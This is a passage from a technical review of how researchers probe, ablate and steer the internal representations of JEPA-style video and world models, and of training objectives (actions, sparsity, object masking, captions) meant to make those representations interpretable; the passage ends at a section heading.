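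If an encoder matched SIGReg's Gaussian target exactly, the division would be entirely arbitrary, because every rotation of the best dictionary would have the same expected loss. LeJEPA's trained encoders don't match the target exactly, so their vectors may still contain sparse structure. None of these studies trained an SAE on vectors from LeJEPA, I-JEPA or V-JEPA 2 encoders. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) instead trains the JEPA itself to produce sparse vectors.

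## Changing the representation to test what the model uses

A network can contain information that doesn't affect its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$. Its hidden layer computes $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, but the output copies only the second value. A probe can read $i+j$ perfectly from the first value, yet changing that value doesn't change the output. To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers have to change the representation and see what happens to the output.

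### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes information from a representation. In the version that Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced, a linear probe with weights $w$ first learns to read a property from the vectors $h$. The method then deletes the probe's direction from every vector:

$$\tilde h = h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

A new probe may still find the property in other directions, so the procedure repeats until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label. If the network then does worse at its own task, it probably relied on something in the deleted directions.

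Deleting any directions damages a vector, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The directions deleted to remove a property may also carry other information, so they gave the property back to the network as an extra input, retrained the layers that follow, and checked whether performance recovered.

They tested the method on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. The last three columns give the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly.

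| Property | Probe accuracy | Nothing deleted | Property deleted | Random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT's predictions depended on the part of speech but not on where phrases start, although probes could read both. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much deleting the property harmed predictions. The last row is hard to interpret because the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and deleting that many at random was almost as harmful.

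Repeated probing can delete more information than necessary. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tests two alternatives that target the property more precisely. One of them, mean projection, deletes the direction between the average vectors of two classes.

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction $d$ to a vector $z$, giving $z+\alpha d$, and checks whether the output changes as intended. Activation patching replaces part of a vector with the corresponding part from another input. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, deletion tests whether the information matters to the output, while patching tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

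The choice of output to measure is crucial. If a researcher steers along a probe's own weights by adding $\alpha w/\|w\|$ to the vector, the probe's score rises by $\alpha\|w\|$ whatever the rest of the network does with the vector, so the increase doesn't show that the model uses that direction.

### Where motion becomes readable in V-JEPA 2

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) combined layer-by-layer probes with ablation and steering. The researchers first used linear probes on three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and on VideoMAE-v2, which predicts pixels, to distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys videos, which differ only at a single breakpoint frame.

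The probes were right about half the time in the early layers of V-JEPA 2. Accuracy rose sharply to between 85 and 95 percent about a third of the way through the encoder, peaked in the middle third, and then fell towards the output. Joseph and colleagues call the sharp rise the Physics Emergence Zone. Punzo and colleagues found the best MVP scores at V-JEPA 2's last layer, so the later decline may depend on the task and the probe.

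To see which quantities become readable, the team rendered 392 videos of a ball rolling at constant speed and 280 of a ball accelerating from rest. Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but could read the direction of motion reliably only from the transition onwards. Before the transition, information about direction was tied to particular places in the frame. After it, a single patch was often enough to read direction, and a probe trained on one half of the frame also worked on the other.

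A classical physics engine would store velocity and derive acceleration from its changes. Joseph and colleagues found no sign of this sequence in V-JEPA 2, where acceleration was readable as early as velocity. The same rise appeared when probes had to detect shuffled videos, but not when they had to count objects or classify images, so it seems to reflect the processing of events over time rather than network depth in general.

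The largest VideoMAE-v2 model showed a similar rise at a similar depth, so the pattern is not specific to latent prediction. Smaller VideoMAE-v2 models did not show it reliably. The analyses of subspaces, attention and steering below cover only V-JEPA 2, so they can't show whether its training objective matters.

### Do the two abilities share a representation?

Joseph and colleagues tested whether V-JEPA 2 might use the direction of motion to judge whether an event is possible, as a physics engine could. They compared the subspace spanned by probes for direction with the one spanned by probes for possibility. From the transition up to the last four layers, the average angle between the two was 69 to 75 degrees, where 90 degrees would mean no overlap, and only 7 to 13 percent of the possibility subspace lay inside the direction subspace. Rotating the latent space would not change either figure.

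The paper's own baseline shows that the angle mostly reflects the size of the subspaces. In a space of $d$ coordinates, a random subspace with $k$ dimensions contains on average a share $k/d$ of any other subspace. At layer 8, the direction subspace had 136 of the 1,024 dimensions, so the overlap expected by chance was 13.3 percent, and the measured overlap was 12.9 percent. In the last four layers, where the direction subspace had 400 dimensions, the overlap rose to 39 percent and the angle fell to about 52 degrees, again matching the baseline.

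Joseph and colleagues conclude that the model does not reuse direction information in its judgments about possibility. The result is consistent with this, but errors in the estimated probe weights would also push the overlap towards chance. Comparing two possibility subspaces fitted on different videos would show how much overlap the method can detect when the information is the same.

The team also counted how many probes they could fit in succession, deleting each probe's directions before fitting the next. Direction of motion took roughly 40 to 50 features near the transition and up to 80 near the output, while possibility took about 20. Individual units responded most strongly to one direction of motion, and their response fell off smoothly on either side, like a cosine curve. Their preferred directions covered the full circle, whereas speed had no circular arrangement.

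These counts don't give the smallest number of dimensions that could hold the information. The probes predict the sine and cosine of the angle. Deleting the two directions along which the vectors covary with those values would remove all linear information about them from the data used to find the directions. Successive probes can take many more rounds, because their weights need not lie along those two directions. The count also varies with the data and the stopping rule. In the steering experiment below, 25 probes were enough to exhaust the direction information at layer 8, whereas the 136 dimensions in the overlap analysis correspond to 68 probes.

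### Suppressing local attention

Transformers move information between patches through attention, in which each patch takes a weighted average of information from the others. At the transition, some of V-JEPA 2's attention heads concentrate on patches close in space and time. Joseph and colleagues set the weights on nearby patches to zero in these layers only, rescaled the remaining weights, and used probes to measure three abilities. Each time step in the table covers two frames.

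| Attention removed within | Direction, $R^2$ | Possible or impossible | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| 13 patches and 6 time steps | below 0 | 50.8% | 11.2% |

Removing attention within three patches and one time step nearly destroyed the information about direction but barely affected image classification. Either removal alone left $R^2$ at 0.94 or higher, so the encoder can apparently compute direction from neighbours in either space or time. Removing three time steps left direction fairly readable but judgments of possibility close to chance, so readable direction is not enough for those judgments.

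This is causal evidence about how the encoder builds the information, and it is stronger than the similarity in depth alone. It does not show that V-JEPA 2's predictor uses direction, because the measured outcomes are again probe scores. Removing an equal amount of long-range attention and comparing the effects would also help to show that the result depends on locality. The most severe removal in the table harmed image classification too, so the effect is selective only for moderate interventions.

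### Steering the direction of motion

For the steering test, the team took layer 8 vectors for balls moving in eight directions and tried to make them all represent motion at 90 degrees. They split each vector into parts inside and outside the direction subspace, then replaced the inside part with coordinates that bring the outputs of all the steering probes as close as possible to 90 degrees.

Steering along a single probe left an average error of more than 80 degrees, about what one would expect without any steering. The error fell below 0.5 degrees when all the probes were used. If the same probes are also used to measure the error, this low figure is nearly guaranteed, because the method sets the coordinates to satisfy them.

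In a stricter test, reported in an appendix, the team fitted 25 steering probes on 240 videos and a separate judging probe on 103 others, then steered the vectors of those 103. Before steering, the judging probe's readings were on average 82.9 degrees from the target. Steering with one to five probes left the error above 50 degrees, while steering with 20 reduced it to 11.9. The edit therefore changed more than the readings of the probes that defined it, but 11.9 degrees is a better measure of its accuracy than 0.5.

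Even the probe used to judge the edits read the vectors at the same layer. The experiment shows that the team found most of the linearly readable information about direction and could overwrite it. It doesn't show that later layers process the edited vector as they would one from a ball moving at 90 degrees, or that the predictor would continue the motion in that direction.

The need for dozens of directions may also come partly from using probe weights. A linear probe's average output over many vectors equals its output for their average. Adding the difference between the average vector for the target direction and the average for the current one therefore shifts every linear probe's average output to its average for the target. This takes only one vector for each pair of directions, although the outputs for individual videos could still be off.

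*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) follows up this work on a smaller VideoMAE model and reports that a single probe direction is enough to steer judgments of possibility. A strong push one way made a probe at layer 5 classify every test video as impossible, and a push the other way made it classify every video as possible. But the direction came from that same probe, so a strong enough push was certain to have this effect. Pushing at layers 6 to 11 had no effect, which Alam interprets as evidence that the physics is localized in the earlier layers. This result was also certain in advance, because a change at layer 6 or later cannot affect a reading taken at layer 5.

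### A decoder that ignores readable information

A decoder gives researchers an independent way to judge success, because they can measure the quantity in the picture it produces. In the third fluid-flow study, Modgil moved a latent vector by up to two standard deviations along a direction, decoded the result, and measured two properties of the flow. "Loudness" is the logarithm of the flow's energy, and "spectral shape" describes how much of that energy is in small swirls rather than large ones.

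Modgil first tested 21 existing autoencoders and pixel predictors, none of them JEPAs, using the four directions of greatest variance in each. None of the 84 directions changed the decoded flow by the required 0.1 logarithmic units per standard deviation, and the largest effect was 0.086, or about 9 percent. A direction fitted with labels predicted spectral shape with a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99, but moving the representation along it barely changed the decoded picture. An untrained encoder had a correlation of 0.96, so training contributed little to the high correlation.

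Prominent directions did not do much better. In an exploratory test, Modgil moved a pixel predictor's representation two standard deviations along the direction that best tracked enstrophy. The enstrophy of the decoded flow changed by only about 1 to 5 percent, and in two of three training runs random directions could change it as much.

Modgil then redesigned the model so that the decoder would have to use particular numbers. One branch of the encoder produces a code of eight numbers that adjusts every stage of the decoder. The other branch supplies the detailed content, but it receives the flow only after it is rescaled to a standard strength, so the original strength can reach the decoder only through the code. The second branch also receives a randomly distorted version of the spectral shape. At the distortion level used in the final design, a probe could still predict the spectral shape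 from that branch's input with an $R^2$ of 0.61, down from 0.97.

The control directions still have to be found within the code. Loudness and shape are strongly correlated in the data, so the directions of greatest variance mix them. Modgil instead searched for the direction whose effect on the decoded flow $y$ is closest to simple rescaling, by minimizing

$$J=\frac{\sum\|y_\alpha-c\,y_0\|^2}{\sum\|y_\alpha-y_0\|^2}$$

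where $y_0$ is the original output, $y_\alpha$ the output after the push, and $c$ the best scaling factor for each picture. Without the denominator, a direction that did nothing would win. For shape, the rule takes the direction of greatest variance among those that leave loudness unchanged in the output. Neither rule uses labels.

The final test used new training runs and unseen data. A control had to have a strong, steady and selective effect without producing unrealistic flows, and the encoder had to recover the intended change from the decoded flow.

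| Models | Loudness control | Shape control |
|---|---|---|
| Final design | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Same design without distorted shape | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Untrained | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

All eight trained models had a loudness control, but only three of five had a shape control. Modgil had required both in at least four, so the result was "partially supported". With so few runs, the 95 percent interval for the success rate runs from 15 to 95 percent. One of the two failures was a weak direction that also produced grid patterns, and the other narrowly missed the realism limit on one of two data sets.

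A second rule for finding shape also worked in three of five runs, but not the same three. In every run, at least one of the two rules produced a valid shape control, so part of the difficulty may be finding the direction. But this count gives each run two chances, and Modgil made it after seeing the results, so it doesn't change the verdict.

Deciding in advance which information should pass through which route improved steerability but made rendering less accurate, with an error about 2.2 times that of an ordinary autoencoder with VICReg. In an earlier version, Modgil had looked for shape among the directions perpendicular to loudness in the code, but the resulting direction changed loudness about as much as shape. Perpendicular subspaces, such as those for direction and possibility in V-JEPA 2, don't necessarily have independent effects either.

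### Whether an edit lasts

A world model's predictions become the input for its next predictions, so a useful edit has to keep working over several steps. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three world models that output images. As a reference, they replaced an internal activation with the one the model computes from the real observation. They compared this with ten methods that estimate the correction, including two based on probes.

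The reference edit improved the next eight predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, and it beat the best estimated edit in eight of the nine. In one platform game, it raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2 to 96.4 percent. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0 percent with the edit and 61.3 percent without it. The models could therefore use a correct change, but probe directions and the other methods usually did not produce one.

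Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, had more success in a simpler setting. Their recurrent model predicts the motion of two colliding discs and was trained on examples in which a disc's velocity suddenly changes. A single edit within a four-dimensional subspace of its 192-dimensional state changed the predicted trajectory, and the model continued along the new trajectory for 12 steps without further intervention. They built the subspace from differences between states with and without the velocity change, instead of from probe weights. The method did not work for position, because those edits failed the specificity checks.

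Measuring only how much the predictions change is less informative. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, pushed the internal vectors of a model of the game Breakout along probe directions for the ball and paddle. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. But larger pushes in almost any direction would change the predictions more. Stronger evidence would be a predicted ball that moves to the intended place while the paddle stays where it is.

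### Steering a model that has no decoder

A JEPA outputs a predicted vector rather than a picture in which researchers could check the position of a ball. They can test what the model uses by editing the current vector and checking whether the prediction changes in the right way. This is more direct than training a decoder afterwards to produce pictures, because that test would show what the decoder uses.

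In the earlier encoding $(p, c, p)$, the predictor uses only the second copy of the position, so editing the first copy changes a probe's reading but not the prediction. For a ball at 0.2 with colour 0.4, changing the first copy to 0.7 gives the vector (0.7, 0.4, 0.2). No real scene produces that vector, so an edit could also fail to change the prediction because the predictor was never trained on such inputs.

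With a simulator, researchers can render the scene $x'$ in which the ball really is at 0.7 and use its vector as a reference. For an encoder $f$, a predictor $g$, an action $a$ and an edit $\delta$, successful steering means

$$g(z+\delta,\,a)\approx g\big(f(x'),\,a\big)$$

In this example, the edit has to change both copies of the position. This test requires a way to produce the altered scene, but not a picture or readable coordinates.

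*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested JEPA predictors by varying the actions instead of editing the vectors. The models were LeWorldModel and PreJEPA, which trains a predictor on frozen DINOv2 vectors. From the same starting state, Vakalis ran different action sequences in the simulator and in the model, then used a linear probe to compare their effects after five steps. The probe measured the speed of a running "cheetah" or the rotation speed of an object spun by a finger. It first had to read the current speed and detect the actions' effect in vectors of real outcomes.

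| Models | Current quantity, $R^2$ | Effect in real outcomes, $R^2$ | Effect in predictions, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, cheetah (3 runs) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| PreJEPA, cheetah (5 runs) | passed | about 0.39 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| LeWorldModel, finger (3 runs) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

For the cheetah, LeWorldModel's predicted effects on speed were worse than predicting no effect. Overall, its vectors moved in broadly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change, but the part of the movement that represented speed was nearly perpendicular to the correct change and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. This speed error could easily go unnoticed in a general measure of prediction error.

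The probe detected the real effects on the cheetah's speed only weakly, so the exact size of the failure is uncertain. PreJEPA mostly underestimated the effects, and only one of the three finger models did worse than predicting no effect. But in every run, the predictions were less accurate than the probe's readings from the real outcomes. A guardrail that uses a probe to check predicted speed could therefore work on observed frames and still misjudge the consequences of an action.

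*Two Actions from One State* (2026) also finds that a readable state is not enough for a JEPA to compare actions correctly. The training data may be one cause. A recording shows what followed the action a robot took, but not what would have followed another action from the same state. Where the recorded behaviour does not vary, the predictor has no examples from which to learn how the outcomes differ.

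## Adding actions, sparsity, objects or language to the objective

Plain prediction usually does not determine the axes of the latent space, so a method that does must add something, such as actions, object boundaries or captions. Researchers can test whether an addition produces interpretable structure by training a JEPA with and without it. The comparison is informative only if the two models differ in little else and the researchers measure the structure itself, not just task performance.

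### Actions that separate the factors

Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, proved that a JEPA can recover each factor in its own coordinate if it trains on sufficiently varied actions. They assume a world with $d$ variables. Each variable's next value depends on some of the current values (its causal parents, $\mathrm{pa}_i$), on the action $a$ and on noise of its own:

$$s_{t,i}=f_i\big(s_{t-1,\mathrm{pa}_i},\,a_{t-1},\,\epsilon_{t,i}\big), \qquad x_t=g(s_t)$$

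The function $g$ renders the state as an observation without losing information. Variables influence each other only from one step to the next, so the new values are independent given the previous state and the action. The training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\big[\log p_\phi(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big]-\lambda H(z_t)$$

The first term rewards the predictor for giving a high probability to the next vector. The second rewards spreading the vectors out, which prevents collapse. The predictor has a separate distribution for each coordinate, so it can match the data only if the coordinates are independent given the previous vector and the action.

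Actions can expose a mixture in this way. Suppose that shaking the track makes the ball's next position uncertain, with a variance of 4, while its colour has a variance of 1. If an encoder rotates position and colour by 45 degrees, its two outputs have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, which a predictor with a separate distribution for each output can't represent. The encoder could remove this covariance by halving the position before the rotation, which makes the variances equal. But if a second action, such as flickering the lights, gives position a variance of 1 and colour a variance of 4, the same encoder's outputs have a covariance of about −1.9. No mixture of this kind has zero covariance under both actions.

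Ruling out curved mixtures takes more actions. Let $q_i$ be the log-probability density of variable $i$'s next value, and collect its first and second derivatives for all variables in a list of $2d$ numbers:

$$w(a)=(q_1',\dots,q_d',\;q_1'',\dots,q_d'')$$

The theorem requires $2d+1$ actions for which the $2d$ differences from a baseline action, $w(a^{(\ell)})-w(a^{(0)})$, are linearly independent. Ten variables therefore need 21 actions.

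The proof writes each true variable as a function $T_i(z)$ of the learned coordinates. Because the predictor treats the coordinates separately, the change in log-probability between two actions can't contain a term that combines coordinates $j$ and $k$. Each action therefore gives one equation, where $\Delta$ is the difference from the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big[\Delta q_i'\,\frac{\partial^2T_i}{\partial z_j\,\partial z_k}+\Delta q_i''\,\frac{\partial T_i}{\partial z_j}\frac{\partial T_i}{\partial z_k}\Big]=0$$

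With $2d$ independent equations for $2d$ unknowns, every unknown must be zero, so no true variable depends on two coordinates at once. Each coordinate is then an invertible function of a single true variable. A coordinate that represents the ball's position may stretch or reverse it, but does not depend on colour. This result is stronger than the recovery up to rotation that Klindt and colleagues proved.

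The condition requires more than a sufficient number of actions. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_i^2$ around an expected value $f_i$, the derivatives are $q_i'=-(s_i-f_i)/\sigma_i^2$ and $q_i''=-1/\sigma_i^2$. If actions change only the expected values, the second derivatives stay the same, and if actions change only the variances, the two derivatives change in proportion, so in both cases the differences are not independent. Actions must therefore change both the expected value and the variance of each variable. For example, motor commands that always move a joint with the same precision would not be enough.

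Liu and colleagues state the theorem for a weight $\lambda>1$ and assume that training reaches the loss's lower bound, where the vectors fill their space evenly and their coordinates are independent. If each coordinate also carries one true variable, the true variables must be independent at any single moment, which is often false for variables that influence each other over time. Setting $\lambda=1$ would avoid this restriction, and the steps of the proof still work.

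### How well A-JEPA separates them

The practical version, action-modulated JEPA (A-JEPA), uses a Gaussian predictor whose means and variances both depend on the action. A contrastive term, which compares the true next vector with vectors from other transitions, stands in for the entropy. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well the model recovers the true factors. It pairs each factor with a different coordinate to maximize the rank correlations, then averages them. Perfect recovery scores 1, but two independent Gaussian factors mixed by a 45-degree rotation would still score about 0.69.

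In simulations with five factors, the MCC rose from 0.857 with five different actions to 0.959 with fifty. The theorem requires eleven, but recovery improved gradually, with no jump at that number. With five to ten factors, A-JEPA scored about 0.90 to 0.96, well above versions of LeWorldModel and PLDM. Letting actions change only the means or only the variances lowered the score, as the theory predicts. Hiding parts of the observation lowered the score from 0.958 to 0.531.

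The balance between the two loss terms mattered a great deal. The best simulation result used a weight of 0.51 on prediction and 0.49 on the contrastive term, or roughly $\lambda=0.96$. Prediction weights below 0.5, which correspond to the range $\lambda>1$ that the theorem covers, gave low scores. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the contrastive term only approximates the entropy, but the successful model differs slightly from the one in the proof.

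Liu and colleagues then trained on images from simulated control tasks. The table gives results from the runs where they chose the number of coordinates. Rollout $R^2$ measures how well five successive predictions match the encoder's own vectors.

| Task | True factors | Coordinates | MCC | Rollout $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 2 | 6 | 0.926 | 0.973 |
| Cube | 7 | 14 | 0.865 | 0.999 |
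| Push-T | 7 | 10 | 0.620 | 0.919 |

On the cube task, A-JEPA recovered the position of the arm's tip and the cube's horizontal position well, but did worse on the cube's height and how far the gripper was open. The cube's height changes only when the arm lifts it, so there may be few actions that distinguish it from other variables. The seven factors also leave out the cube's rotation, which probes could barely recover from LeWorldModel. On Push-T, two of the seven factors describe the pusher's movement to the next frame, which isn't shown in the single frame the encoder receives.

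A-JEPA had a higher MCC than LeWorldModel and PLDM on these tasks and on the two-room navigation task. For the cube, a nonlinear decoder recovered the state from PLDM's vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.989, although PLDM's MCC was only 0.485. The vectors contained the factors in mixed form, which a probe score alone would not have shown.

The comparison still favours A-JEPA somewhat. The team chose the number of coordinates partly by A-JEPA's MCC, which requires knowing the true factors, and then gave the other models the same number. A-JEPA also differs from them in its predictor, its noise model and its protection against collapse, so the image tests can't show which difference separated the factors. With 14 coordinates for seven factors, the MCC doesn't measure what the other seven coordinates contain.

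In another test on Reacher, Liu and colleagues shifted one coordinate at a time, ran the predictor and decoded the result into a picture. Shifting the inner joint's coordinate moved both segments of the arm, while shifting the outer joint's mainly moved the outer segment. This is direct evidence that the coordinates are steerable. They also take it as support for a learned causal link from the inner joint to the outer one. But turning an arm at the shoulder moves the forearm even if the elbow angle stays the same. The model also fixes the order of coordinates in advance and allows links in only one direction, so it could not have learned the reverse link between these two.

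A-JEPA's predictions transferred well to new robots. After training on three kinds of robot, A-JEPA reached a rollout $R^2$ at 20 steps of 0.91 and 0.90 on two other kinds, compared with 0.01 and 0.52 for LeWorldModel. Rollout $R^2$ measures how well a model predicts its own vectors, so these results don't show that the vectors describe the new robots' joints.

### Using the action as a target

Actions can also replace the Gaussian target as the protection against collapse. Boylan and Hokamp (2026), in *No Gaussian Required*, removed SIGReg from LeWorldModel and added a small network that infers the action from two successive vectors. The network's guess $\hat a_i$ has to be closer to the true action $a_i$ than to the other actions in the batch:

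$$\mathcal L_{\text{NCE}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii})}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ij})}, \qquad s_{ij}=-\frac{\|\hat a_i-a_j\|^2}{\tau\,d_a}$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions in the batch, $d_a$ is the number of components in an action and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. If the encoder maps every image to the same vector, the network makes the same prediction for every transition, and the loss can't fall below $\log N$, the value for random guessing, which is 6.9 for 1,000 actions. The extra network isn't needed after training, so planning takes the same amount of computation as before.

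An earlier method, *Sensorimotor World Models*, used the squared error of the inferred action instead. In Boylan and Hokamp's version, two of three Reacher runs collapsed, while none of the contrastive runs did. The table compares SIGReg with the contrastive loss in otherwise matching models.

| Planning success | SIGReg | Contrastive action loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 85.5% | 90.7% |
| Reacher | 68.8% | 68.3% |
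| Push-T | 93.2% | 86.7% |
| Cube | 66.2% | 78.8% |
| Scene with several objects | 58.0% | 80.0% |

In the last task, random actions succeeded in 52 percent of attempts, so the SIGReg model was barely better than chance.

In Push-T, a linear probe recovers the block's angle less accurately with the action loss than with SIGReg. Its $R^2$ fell from 0.791 to 0.514, although the average over all probed quantities fell only from 0.701 to 0.675. Many actions don't touch the block, so its angle often doesn't help to identify the action, and the loss does little to make the encoder keep it. The method needs no labels beyond the recorded actions, but it would make a guardrail about the block harder to write.

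Boylan and Hokamp measured decodability and planning but not disentanglement. Their loss gives little reason to expect disentanglement, because the inverse network can undo a rotation of the vectors before making its prediction. In A-JEPA, by contrast, the actions change the noise in each factor differently, and because the predictor uses separate distributions, these differences favor certain axes.

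### What an extra target guarantees

The action is only one possible target. In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed a JEPA that must also predict a chosen quantity $p$, such as a reward, from each vector. They assume a deterministic world and perfect training, so that the model always predicts both the next vector and $p$ without error. Two observations must then have different vectors if $p$ differs between them now, or would differ after the same sequence of actions.

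If two observations have the same vector, the network predicts the same value of $p$ for both, so their true values must be equal. The transition model also predicts the same next vector for both after any action, so the same reasoning applies to the next step.

Yu and colleagues tested this with images that contain zero to eight objects, where each action adds or removes one. The reward is 1 for one chosen count and 0 for the others. If the chosen count is four, images with two and three objects both have a reward of 0. Adding an object raises the reward to 1 only for the three-object image, so the encoder has to represent the two images differently. By the same reasoning, it has to distinguish all nine counts.

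| Training target | What the vectors looked like |
|---|---|
| Next vector and reward | Nine clusters, one per count |
| Reward only | Three coarse groups |
| Next vector only | Complete collapse |
| Next vector and a random function of the image | No grouping by count |

In the first case, a decoder could not recover the objects' shapes, colours or positions. With the random function, which differs for almost every pair of images, the decoder could recover the positions and some of the shape and colour information. The extra target therefore determined which information the representation retained, and neither loss alone produced the nine clusters. This agrees with the earlier experiment, in which a visual cue became readable only after training included the reward.

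The guarantee rules out merging images that differ in the relevant way, but it doesn't ensure that equivalent images are merged. During training, compact clusters sometimes spread into large blobs, and Yu and colleagues show the vectors from when the clusters were tightest. The theorem also doesn't specify how far apart different vectors must be or which coordinates separate them. The evidence about structure consists of plots and distances between vectors, with no score for individual coordinates. The main drawback is that someone has to choose and label a target in advance.

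### Sparse groups of coordinates

Sparsity can favour certain axes without labels. Hartman and Varshney (2025), in *SparseJEPA*, add a penalty to I-JEPA's loss, along with a second term that limits the information in the vectors:

$$\lambda\sum_{g=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big\|W^{(g)}_{\cdot,j}\big\|_2$$

$W^{(g)}_{\cdot,j}$ is the vector of weights connecting coordinate $j$ to group $g$. The penalty adds up the lengths of these vectors, not their squares, so it tends to set whole vectors to zero and leave each group dependent on few coordinates. Suppose one group depends only on the ball's position. If position has its own coordinate, the weights can be 1 and 0, for a penalty of 1. If the encoding is rotated by 45 degrees, the group depends on both coordinates, with weights of about 0.71 each, for a penalty of 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the unmixed encoding, provided the groups match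 real divisions in the data. Hartman and Varshney don't explain how the model finds such groups.

The evidence consists of the accuracy of linear probes on a very small model that they trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs.

| Probe accuracy | JEPA | SparseJEPA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 40.01% | 45.40% |
| Places205 | 21.24% | 23.36% |
| Counting objects | 59.13% | 62.33% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 16.52% | 19.63% |

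The gains are consistent, but the paper has no repeated runs, and the baseline is weak. A much larger I-JEPA model trained on far more images reaches 87.5 percent on CIFAR-100. Nobody checked whether the groups correspond to objects or attributes, so the claim that SparseJEPA is more interpretable has no direct support.

The accompanying theorem doesn't fill this gap. Its main step shows that if each group is a function of a separate part of the data, the groups can't depend on each other more than those parts do. This is true of any such function, including one that outputs a constant.

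### Masking whole objects

*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) starts with a frozen encoder that already separates each video frame into a few "slots", each a vector meant to describe one object. Training hides some objects' slots in every observed frame except the first, which identifies the object. The predictor has to fill in the missing history from the other objects and predict what all the objects do next.

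A model that sees one ball's full history can often predict its path from that history alone. If the history is missing, the model has to infer from the other balls where a collision sent it. To isolate this effect, Nam and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without hiding history, and tested both versions on CLEVRER, a set of questions about videos of colliding objects. A separate network answered the questions from the predicted slots.

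| Objects hidden | Counterfactual questions, first encoder | Counterfactual questions, second encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7% | 41.1% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 43.1% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 60.2% |
| 3 | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 68.8% | 34.1% |

Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if an object had been absent. Masking objects helped with both encoders, but masking four worked best with one encoder and hurt performance with the other. On Push-T, masking one object raised planning success from 76.0 to 88.7 percent. DINO-WM, which uses a vector for every image patch, reached 91.3 percent, but it needed about a hundred times as many input numbers and took more than eight times as long to plan.

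This well-controlled test shows that masking improves predictions about interactions. The frozen encoder had already separated the objects before the JEPA's training began, so the test doesn't show that masking can separate them. The coordinates inside each slot can still mix an object's position, colour and speed. The method also needs a preset number of slots, and Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the frozen encoder limits the results.

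The word "causal" could also mislead. The paper proves that the best prediction of a hidden object uses every variable that adds information about it, but those variables need not be its causes. If an unseen gust of wind moves two balls at once, each ball helps to predict the other although neither pushes the other. Nam and colleagues explicitly don't claim to identify causes. Their evidence about the model's internal structure consists of examples in which the predictor's attention concentrates on physically relevant objects.

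### Letting captions guide the prediction

Language can supply categories that the prediction objective alone does not favour. *Text-Conditional JEPA for Learning Semantically Rich Visual Representations* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes TC-JEPA, in which the predictor receives captions as well as the visible patches of an image. If a bookshelf behind a dog is hidden, the visible patches may fit a bare wall equally well, but a caption that mentions the bookshelf resolves the ambiguity.

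At several layers of the predictor, each patch takes a weighted average of the caption's words. Two extra loss terms encourage each patch to match only a few words and to match the same words at every layer. The image encoder never receives the text, so it works without captions after training.

Encoders tend to keep what the predictor can predict, and captions help it predict features that people have words for, so captions may make the encoder's vectors more semantic. The categories then come largely from the captions. Another model wrote most of the captions, averaging more than eight sentences per image, so TC-JEPA depends indirectly on the image and text data used to train that model.

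With the largest encoder, a linear probe's accuracy rose from 79.3 percent for I-JEPA to 80.4 percent on ImageNet, and from 47.6 to 54.8 percent on iNaturalist, where the task is to name species. The standard score for a linear readout that labels every part of a scene rose from 36.9 to 39.5. Performance dropped when Huang and colleagues used the same captions but removed the two extra terms, or represented each caption by a single vector. The gains therefore depend on how the text enters the predictor as well as on its presence.

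These results measure task performance. The direct evidence of interpretable structure is a few pictures in which words match sensible image patches, and those matches arise in the predictor, not in the encoder that people keep after training. Huang and colleagues did not score individual coordinates or extracted features. An encoder trained this way may be easier to describe in words, but each of its coordinates can still mix several factors.

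### Predicting more than one possibility

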